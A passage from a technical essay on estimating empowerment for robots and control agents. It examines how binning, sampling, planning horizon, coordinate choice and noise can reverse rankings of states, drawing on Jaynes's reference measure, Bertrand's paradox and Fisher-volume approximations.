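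The inversion in this example is therefore an error caused by the long time step. The published maps use four steps and other settings, so a real effect may also contribute to them. But if the ranking changes with the budget, an engineer should recompute it with more accurate equations before concluding that a different state is better for a stronger robot.

### Where the methods agree

With a weak motor, the upright position ranked above the hanging one under all four methods that Salge and colleagues tried: binning, the Monte Carlo method, and the linear method with either the equations of motion or sampled data. All four also gave high scores to states along a path to the top, and a controller that looks only a short way ahead needs such a path to follow.

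*Unsupervised Real-Time Control through Variational Empowerment* (2017) estimates the agent's influence without limiting the motor to a few settings, as Jung and colleagues did, or using a linear approximation of the pendulum. The estimate is still highest in the upright position, and the controller trained with this method reliably swings the pendulum up.

Estimators that agree on the easiest comparisons may still disagree on the rest of the ranking. Zhao and colleagues compared maps from five learned estimators, including their own. For a ball in a box, all five gave high scores in the middle and low scores near the walls. For the pendulum, only their own method and the variational one produced maps similar to the analytical solution, so much of the disagreement between the maps comes from estimation error, not from differences in the agent's power.

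Zhao and colleagues treat the analytical solution as the ground truth, but it comes from the same three-step approximation that Salge and colleagues used. They say that the approximation holds for small enough time steps. With long steps, an estimator could differ from the analytical solution because the estimator describes the pendulum more accurately.

### False differences from grids and samples

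The position of a grid can create a ranking even when all its cells are the same size. In the earlier example from Salge and colleagues, rounding to whole numbers gave an agent that moves in steps of 0.2 a higher score at 1.5 than at 1.0. If the agent can also stay where it is, the scores are 1 bit and 0 bits.

If the analyst rounds down instead, the cells stay the same width but their edges move, and the ranking reverses. The outcomes from 1.0 (0.8, 1.0 and 1.2) become 0, 1 and 1, while those from 1.5 all become 1. With cells 0.1 wide, the three outcomes from either starting point fall in separate cells, and the scores tie at 1.58 bits.

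Finer cells reduce this kind of error but may not remove it. A reachable stretch of 25 centimetres overlaps three or four 10-centimetre cells, depending on where it begins, a difference of 0.42 bits. With one-centimetre cells it overlaps 25 or 26, a difference of 0.06 bits. An analyst can also place the grid at random many times and average the counts. On average, a stretch of length L overlaps L/ε + 1 cells of width ε, wherever it lies. But if a real sensor rounds positions in a fixed way, averaging would be a mistake, because the agent really can distinguish more outcomes from some positions than from others.

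*The Informational Cost of Agency* (2026) is more optimistic about binning for a related measure of how efficiently an agent interacts with its surroundings. It argues that when two systems are measured with the same bins, any systematic bias affects both equally and leaves their classification unchanged. The paper reports that its distinction between systems with and without responsive agency held under very different choices of bins.

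A broad classification may well stay the same when the resolution changes, but the rounding example shows that the same bins can affect two states unequally. The argument about bias is therefore not enough to show that a ranking will stay the same, especially between states with similar scores.

Sparsely filled bins can also create false differences, because they make every action seem to have its own outcome. *On the Theory and Algorithm for rigorous discretization* (2014) points out that the mutual information estimated from N observations of two variables can lie anywhere between 0 and log N depending on the bin size, regardless of the true value.

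When bins are sparsely filled, a state where the agent has no control can score higher than one where it has real control. Suppose an analyst tries five actions 200 times each in two states. In the first, the actions have no effect and the outcomes scatter evenly over 500 bins. In the second, some actions reliably lead to one outcome and the rest to another. The second state scores 1 bit, while the estimate for the first averages about 1.3 bits with the five actions weighted equally, and maximising over the weights can only raise it.

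More data corrects this ranking if the bins stay fixed. With a hundred times as many trials, the false information falls to about 0.01 bits. But if the bins get finer as the data accumulate, the error can persist however large the sample becomes. Refining the grid avoids this error only if the number of samples per bin also grows.

Sampling affected the linear method too. Salge and colleagues estimated the pendulum's response from 625 action sequences, which either covered every combination of five motor levels over four steps or were chosen at random. The regular samples gave a map close to the one from the equations. The random samples gave a noisy map that showed little more than the area of low scores around the hanging position. A controller using the noisy map could move the pendulum out of that position but usually failed to balance it at the top.

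Jung and colleagues found a similar error when an empowerment-maximising controller rode a simulated bicycle. The bicycle started upright but rolling sideways at 20 degrees per second. It stayed up when it rolled to one side and fell when it rolled to the other, although the two starting states are mirror images and should have the same empowerment. When Jung and colleagues used more samples, the controller could balance the bicycle from both states. Comparing states that should have equal empowerment is an easy way to check for estimation errors, even when nobody knows the correct value.

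### How far ahead the agent looks

The horizon can reverse a ranking even when the cells are fixed and every calculation is exact. Suppose one agent starts in the centre of a closed room of three by three cells, and another in the middle of a long corridor one cell wide. At each step, an agent can stay or move to an adjacent cell, but not diagonally.

| Steps | Cells within reach in the room | Cells within reach in the corridor |
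|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 3 |
| 2 | 9 | 5 |
| 4 | 9 | 9 |
| 10 | 9 | 21 |

The room offers more choice over the next few seconds, but the corridor offers more later. Both rankings are correct, so a finer grid or more data would not help an engineer choose between them. Tiomkin and colleagues define empowerment as depending on both the state and the horizon, but leave the horizon out of their notation for convenience. This causes no problems while the horizon is fixed, but maps with different horizons measure different quantities.

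Ji and colleagues show a similar change in an eight-by-eight grid with internal walls. They measure empowerment over a random future time, which is on average one step away when γ = 0.5 and 19 steps away when γ = 0.95. With the shorter horizon, the states with high empowerment include the centres of the two sides of the room. With the longer horizon, the doorway has the highest empowerment, because the agent can commit to either side from there.

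A very long horizon can remove the ranking. Schneider, Krug and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment*, mapped empowerment in a grid world over horizons of 1, 3, 5 and 32 steps. The 32-step map was mostly flat because the agent could reach most cells from almost anywhere. To avoid choosing one horizon, they propose discounted empowerment, a weighted sum of the scores for all horizons in which the weight is multiplied by a factor λ between 0 and 1 for each extra step.

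A discounted sum includes both short and long horizons, but the ranking can still depend on λ. In the example above, the room scores higher with λ = 0.7 and the corridor with λ = 0.8, so the engineer still has to decide how much later options matter. The sum is still useful because it changes gradually with λ and has no cutoff at a fixed number of steps.

The system's dynamics may suggest a sensible horizon. *Control Capacity of Partially Observable Dynamic Systems in Continuous Time* (2017) calls the horizon "the essential free parameter of the empowerment formalism", but finds that a characteristic time may emerge from the dynamics alone. A pendulum has a natural period, for example, and a drone has a stopping time. But a robot that must avoid a wall now and manage its battery over the next hour has several relevant times, and the dynamics do not determine which should count most.

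Daubt and Redder consider the horizon more critical to log-volume than the number of simulated trajectories is. They leave open how quickly the estimate improves with more trajectories, so it is hard to know when a small difference between two volumes is reliable. Chung and colleagues report that their controller is highly sensitive to the planning horizon and that a longer horizon does not steadily improve its performance. They describe choosing the horizon as an open challenge for empowerment-based control in general.

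No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have systematically varied the resolution, noise or horizon and reported how the ranking of states changed. Schneider and colleagues show maps for four horizons, and Ji and colleagues compare two discount factors, but neither group counts how many pairs of states switch order. Chung and colleagues report their controllers' performance but not how the ranking changes with the horizon. It is therefore still unclear how common ranking reversals are in realistic robots, or how large a gap between two scores must be before an engineer can rely on it.

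## Whether a change of coordinates should change power

A change of coordinates can reverse a ranking by log-volume, even though it changes only how an analyst writes the states down. A longer horizon or a better sensor can also change the ranking, but the new ranking may well be correct, because what the agent can do or detect has changed.

Suppose a two-kilogram cart is either at rest or already rolling. Within a given time, it can reach any speed from 0 to 1 metre per second if it starts at rest, and any speed from 2 to 2.8 metres per second if it is already rolling. For this mass, the kinetic energy in joules is the square of the speed, so an engineer could record energy instead of speed without losing any information.

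| Coordinate | Reachable from rest | Reachable when rolling | Log-volumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed, in m/s | 0 to 1 (length 1) | 2 to 2.8 (length 0.8) | 0 and −0.32 bits |
| Energy, in J | 0 to 1 (length 1) | 4 to 7.84 (length 3.84) | 0 and 1.94 bits |

The resting cart has more power when measured by speed, but the rolling cart has more when measured by energy. The order reverses because energy depends on the square of speed, and squaring stretches high speeds more than low ones. Changing the unit of speed could not reverse the order, because it would multiply both lengths by the same factor.

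A finer grid does not help either. However small the cells are, the resting cart has more power if they are equal in speed, and the rolling cart has more if they are equal in energy. Because the two reachable ranges do not overlap, some smooth change of coordinates can give them any two lengths. A change of coordinates cannot alter whether one reachable set contains another, so rankings by inclusion stay the same.

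### Entropy, capacity and the placing of noise

If Y = g(X) is a smooth one-to-one relabelling of X, differential entropy changes by the average logarithm of the local stretching:

h(Y) = h(X) + E[log₂ |g′(X)|].

In several dimensions, the determinant of the matrix of partial derivatives replaces g′. For the cart, g′ is 2x. If the rolling cart's outcomes are spread evenly over speed, their entropy is −0.32 bits in speed and −0.32 + 2.26 = 1.93 bits in energy. The maximum in energy is slightly higher, at 1.94 bits, because reaching it requires spreading the outcomes evenly over energy instead. According to *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, the assumed standard gives equal weight to equal small volumes in the chosen coordinates.

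Empowerment is a difference of two entropies, so the correction cancels, but only if the analyst converts the noise to the new coordinates along with the states. Suppose the error in the speed reading has a standard deviation of 0.01 m/s at every speed. In energy, that error is about 0.01 J at 0.5 m/s and 0.048 J at 2.4 m/s. An analyst who records energies but adds noise of 0.01 J everywhere is describing a different sensor.

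| Noise | Empowerment from rest | Empowerment when rolling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 m/s, recorded as speed | 4.60 bits | 4.27 bits |
| The same noise, recorded as energy | 4.60 bits | 4.27 bits |
| New noise of 0.01 J at every energy | 4.60 bits | 6.54 bits |

Near rest, noise can push a speed reading below zero, so the energy record must keep the reading's sign. Otherwise, squaring would give the same energy for two readings of equal size and opposite sign, which could lose information.

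Where noise is added matters most in a learned latent space, where nobody chose the coordinates. Zhao and colleagues' method, Latent-GCE, adds equal noise to latent states. Its network predicts these states as a matrix times a coded action. Suppose an action adds an amount a to the cart's speed s. If the latent state is the speed, the network can predict s + a exactly, as the row (s, 1) times the code (1, a). If the latent state is the energy, the network can predict (s + a)² exactly, as the row (s², 2s, 1) times the code (1, a, a²).

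The decoder can recover the original speed and action in both versions, so both have zero training error. But equal latent noise means equal errors in speed in one version and equal errors in energy in the other. Training may favour one version for reasons unrelated to what the cart can do, such as the number of values allowed in the code. Adding the noise to the camera image before encoding it would avoid the problem, because an encoder that loses no information cannot change the capacity.

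### Jaynes's reference measure

The physicist Edwin Jaynes proposed a repair that makes the assumed standard explicit. Place n points along the continuum so that, as n grows, the share of points near x approaches a density m(x). If X has density f, the probability that belongs to a point at x is about f(x)/(n m(x)). The ordinary entropy of this finite list is then approximately

log₂ n − ∫ f(x) log₂ [f(x)/m(x)] dx.

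The first term grows without limit, but it is the same for every f, so Jaynes dropped it. The remainder is the entropy of X relative to m. Relabelling divides f and m by the same stretching factor, which leaves their ratio and the entropy unchanged.

If an agent can reach any point of a set without noise, its highest relative entropy is the logarithm of the set's weight under m. If m is uniform over speeds from 0 to 3 m/s, the resting cart's range has a weight of 33% and the rolling cart's has 27%. If m is instead uniform over energies from 0 to 9 J, which cover the same states, the weights are 11% and 43%. Once m is fixed, the ranking is the same in every coordinate, but which cart scores higher still depends on the choice of m.

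In *Prior Probabilities*, Jaynes (1968) tried to derive the measure m from the symmetries of the problem. He required that two people with the same prior information assign the same probabilities, so m must keep its form under any transformation that turns the problem into an equivalent one. For an unknown scale, where the information favours no particular unit, this gives a weight proportional to 1/x.

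That weight would treat speed and energy alike, because squaring x doubles the weight of every range. But it gives infinite weight to any range that extends down to zero, so the resting cart would have an infinite score. A symmetry can therefore determine a measure that isn't useful for a particular comparison.

### Bertrand's paradox

Jaynes was addressing an old difficulty with the principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities should get equal probabilities when nothing favours one over another. In 1889 Joseph Bertrand asked for the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle. The answer is 1/2 if the chord's distance from the centre is uniform, 1/3 if the angles where it meets the circle are uniform, and 1/4 if its midpoint is uniform over the disc. Giving every reachable state equal weight has the same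 difficulty, since the weight could be uniform over speed or over energy.

Shackel's *Bertrand's Paradox and the Principle of Indifference* identifies two strategies for resolving the paradox. Jaynes uses the one that makes the problem well posed. His *The Well-Posed Problem* (1973) imagines someone tossing long straws onto the circle. Bertrand's question does not specify the circle's exact size or position, so a definite answer should not change when the circle shrinks or moves slightly. Uniform angles fail the size test, uniform midpoints fail the position test, and only uniform distances pass both, which makes the answer 1/2.

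Jaynes and a colleague, Charles Tyler, then tossed broom straws from a standing position onto a five-inch circle on the floor. The chord lengths from 128 successful tosses closely matched the prediction. Jaynes acknowledged that a precise machine could produce any distribution, and expected the predicted one only when the tosser's errors in aim were large compared with the circle.

The experiment shows that a physical symmetry can be evidence for a measure. But nobody draws outcomes at random from a reachable set, so a measure over that set has no frequencies to match unless it describes something else that happens, such as sensor errors or the tasks people give a robot.

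### A volume supplied by noise

Sensor errors can supply Jaynes's reference measure when they are small. The necessary quantity is Fisher information, which measures how sharply the distribution of outcomes changes as the action changes. For an action described by one number a, it is

J(a) = E[(∂ ln p(S|a)/∂a)²].

If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ and each unit of action moves the outcome by r, then J is r²/σ². The square root of J therefore tells us how many standard deviations the outcome moves per unit of action. With d action variables, J is a d-by-d matrix, and the Fisher volume of the action space is

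V = ∫ √(det J(a)) da.

To see how V relates to capacity, suppose the agent chooses actions with density w(a). An observer who sees the outcome can infer the action up to a small error, which is approximately Gaussian with covariance J(a)⁻¹. The entropy of that error is (d/2) log₂(2πe) − log₂ √(det J(a)). Subtracting its average from the entropy of the actions gives

I(A;S) ≈ −∫ w log₂ [w/√(det J)] da − (d/2) log₂(2πe).

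The integral, with its minus sign, is Jaynes's relative entropy with √(det J) as the reference measure. Its highest value is log₂ V, so

empowerment ≈ log₂ V − (d/2) log₂(2πe).

The constant is about 2.05 bits per dimension. The agent reaches the maximum by choosing actions with density proportional to √(det J), a distribution called the Jeffreys prior.

Relabelling the outcomes leaves V unchanged, because the stretching factor does not depend on the action and drops out of the derivative. Relabelling the actions also leaves V unchanged. For example, if b = 2a, √J halves while the range of actions doubles. Abbott and Machta (2017) point out this invariance in *A Scaling Law From Discrete to Continuous Solutions of Channel Capacity Problems*. They also note that, for a long range, Fisher length is proportional to the number of distinguishable outcomes.

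For the cart with a speed error of 0.01 m/s, V is 100 from rest and 80 when rolling, whether the engineer records speed or energy. If the error were instead 0.01 J at every energy, V would be 100 from rest and 384 when rolling. The ranking now depends on the noise rather than the coordinate. In the corridor with one-centimetre noise, V is 200 in the middle and 100 at the wall, again a one-bit gap.

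Statisticians found this result while looking for a neutral starting point for inference. In their setting, an unknown parameter takes the place of the action and the data take the place of the outcome. In *Reference priors for exponential families with increasing dimension*, Clarke and Ghosal (2010) credit José Bernardo with recognising, in *Reference Posterior Distributions for Bayesian Inference* (1979), that capacity is the fastest average rate at which a statistician can learn. They add that Ibragimov and Hasminsky had shown in 1973 that the Jeffreys prior achieves this rate in the limit of many observations.

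Berger, Bernardo and Sun (2009) call Bernardo's original formulation largely informal. For a modern treatment, Clarke and Ghosal point to Barron and Clarke (1995), *Jeffreys' prior is asymptotically least favorable under entropy risk*. The theorem concerns many independent observations, but averaging many readings has the same effect as reducing Gaussian noise. *Optimizing information transmission in optogenetic Wnt signaling* (2025) applies the limit to signalling in cells and notes that it also holds for a single precise experiment.

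*From Bayesian Asymptotics to General Large-Scale MIMO Capacity* (Yang and Combes, 2025) extends the theorem to radio receivers with many antennas. This version allows a hard limit on each input as well as a limit on average power. That is useful for empowerment, because the linear Gaussian method ignores hard limits. For example, the corridor robot scores 5.60 bits in the middle of the corridor with only its one-metre limit, and 5.54 bits when the average budget of 0.25 m² used earlier also applies.

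The theorem requires smooth noise and a one-to-one match between actions and outcome distributions. Uniform noise on a bounded interval fails the first condition because its density jumps at the edges. A robot that makes two moves along a line fails the second if only their total affects the outcome. The determinant is then zero, even though the robot still has choices. The analyst can fix this by treating the total as the action.

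### Where the approximation fails

When noise is not small, Fisher volume can be badly wrong, because a direction too short to be useful still multiplies the volume.

Suppose a robot can reach any point in a strip two metres long and one millimetre wide, with noise of one centimetre in each direction. Its Fisher volume is 200 × 0.1 = 20, and the formula gives 0.23 bits. But its true capacity is at least 5.60 bits, which it can achieve using only movement along the strip. A second robot, with the same noise, can reach any point in a square with sides of 20 centimetres. Its Fisher volume is 400, and the formula gives 4.55 bits. Its true capacity is at most about 5.1 bits, so the formula ranks the two robots in the wrong order. If the noise were a hundredth of a millimetre, sideways movement in the strip would become useful, and the robot in the square would have the higher capacity.

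In *Far from Asymptopia*, Abbott and Machta (2022) show how severe this problem can become with many dimensions. They modelled a mixture of radioactive substances that decay at different unknown rates, with 26 noisy measurements of the total activity. As they increased the number of rates from 1 to 26, most of the new directions were far too short for the measurements to detect. The Jeffreys prior still gave its weight to the regions where these directions were longest. With 26 rates, the measurements conveyed less than one bit about parameters drawn from this prior. When parameters were drawn from the best distribution for the actual noise level, adding rates beyond the third hardly changed the information conveyed.

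Abbott and Machta find that the amount of data needed to justify the Jeffreys prior grows exponentially with the number of parameters in models like the ones they study. They recommend maximising mutual information at the actual noise level instead of assuming unlimited data. A robot with many joints may pose a similar problem, with a few directions of movement that matter and many that its sensors can barely detect. For a power score, their recommendation means computing empowerment itself and using Fisher volume only as an approximation.

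The approximation needs less data when the model is better behaved. Clarke and Ghosal prove that it can hold even as the number of parameters grows with the number of observations. Their proof requires the number of parameters to grow more slowly than the cube root of the number of observations for independent normal variables, and more slowly than the ninth root for multinomial data. They do not know whether these rates are the best possible.

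The best actions also differ from those the formula suggests, since a finite list of them is usually enough. For Gaussian noise on an interval, Abbott and Machta derived in an earlier paper how this list grows as the noise shrinks. Reducing the noise to an eighth makes the list about sixteen times as long. The smooth Jeffreys prior appears only in the limit as the noise approaches zero.

### The case for invariance and the case for a metric

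People who want an invariant score argue that relabeling states should not change power. A cart gains no ability when an engineer records its energy instead of its speed. If the score changed with the coordinates, the engineer could choose coordinates that produce a preferred ranking.

Invariance also makes it possible to compare very different agents. Salge and colleagues want empowerment to apply uniformly to money in a bank account, social status among chimpanzees and the concentration of sugar around a bacterium. They also want comparable scores when an agent's body changes. Empowerment can be measured in bits in all these cases, whereas no unit of length would apply to them all.

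Defenders of a chosen metric reply that some coordinates contain information about what matters. Suppose one person can set a bank balance to any whole number of pence up to £10, while another can choose between nothing and £1 million. The first person has almost 10 bits of empowerment and the second has one. An invariant score based only on the balance cannot reflect that a penny is a small difference and a million pounds a large one. Metres can likewise matter for a drone, which needs physical space to avoid a collision, and Daubt and Redder measure its options by the volume of that space.

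In the bank account example, a million pounds matters because of what its owner can do next, so a score that included later purchases would probably favour the second person even without a metric on money. But such a score requires a model of everything the money could buy, and a horizon long enough to include it. When the model leaves out some of these consequences, a metric can summarise them. The summary may be wrong, but ignoring the consequences is also an assumption.

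A volume score is also invariant if everyone carries the metric along when relabelling the states. Goals can be translated in the same way. Someone who wants this cart to travel at 2.5 m/s wants it to have 6.25 J of energy, so attainable utility is the same under either description. It can change only if the analyst draws new random goals that vary smoothly in energy instead of speed. Both sides can therefore accept that relabelling alone should not change power. They disagree about whether a metric belongs among the facts about the agent and its purposes, or whether the dynamics and the noise are enough.

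### Evidence for a choice in practice

When the score should represent what the agent can distinguish, an engineer can measure the noise, for example by repeating the same commands a hundred times at 0.5 m/s and at 2.4 m/s. If the noise is uniform in speed, the speed readings should scatter by the same amount at both speeds. If it is uniform in energy, they should scatter about five times less at the higher speed. A hundred trials would easily tell the two cases apart.

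If the score is meant to represent usefulness, a record of past tasks is better evidence. If people ask for speeds spread evenly between 0 and 3 m/s, the resting cart can meet 33% of the requests and the rolling cart 27%. If they instead ask for impacts spread evenly between 0 and 9 J, the resting cart can meet 11% and the rolling cart 43%. The engineer still has to decide whether future tasks will resemble past ones, which depends on how the robot will be used and not on notation.

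Experiments on behaviour can also help if they compare different measures. Daubt and Redder found that adding a volume term improved a simulated drone's success rate. They tested versions of the term with different values of the constant c, but every version measured volume in ordinary space. To test the metric, they would need to train otherwise identical drones, some with volume measured in metres and others in units of the drone's own positioning error, and compare how often they collide. Fewer collisions with metres would support using metres for avoiding walls, but not for managing a battery.

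One of Zhao and colleagues' tests, stabilising a pendulum at the top, is too easy to distinguish the candidate measures. A useful comparison should include pairs of states that the measures rank differently, such as the two carts.
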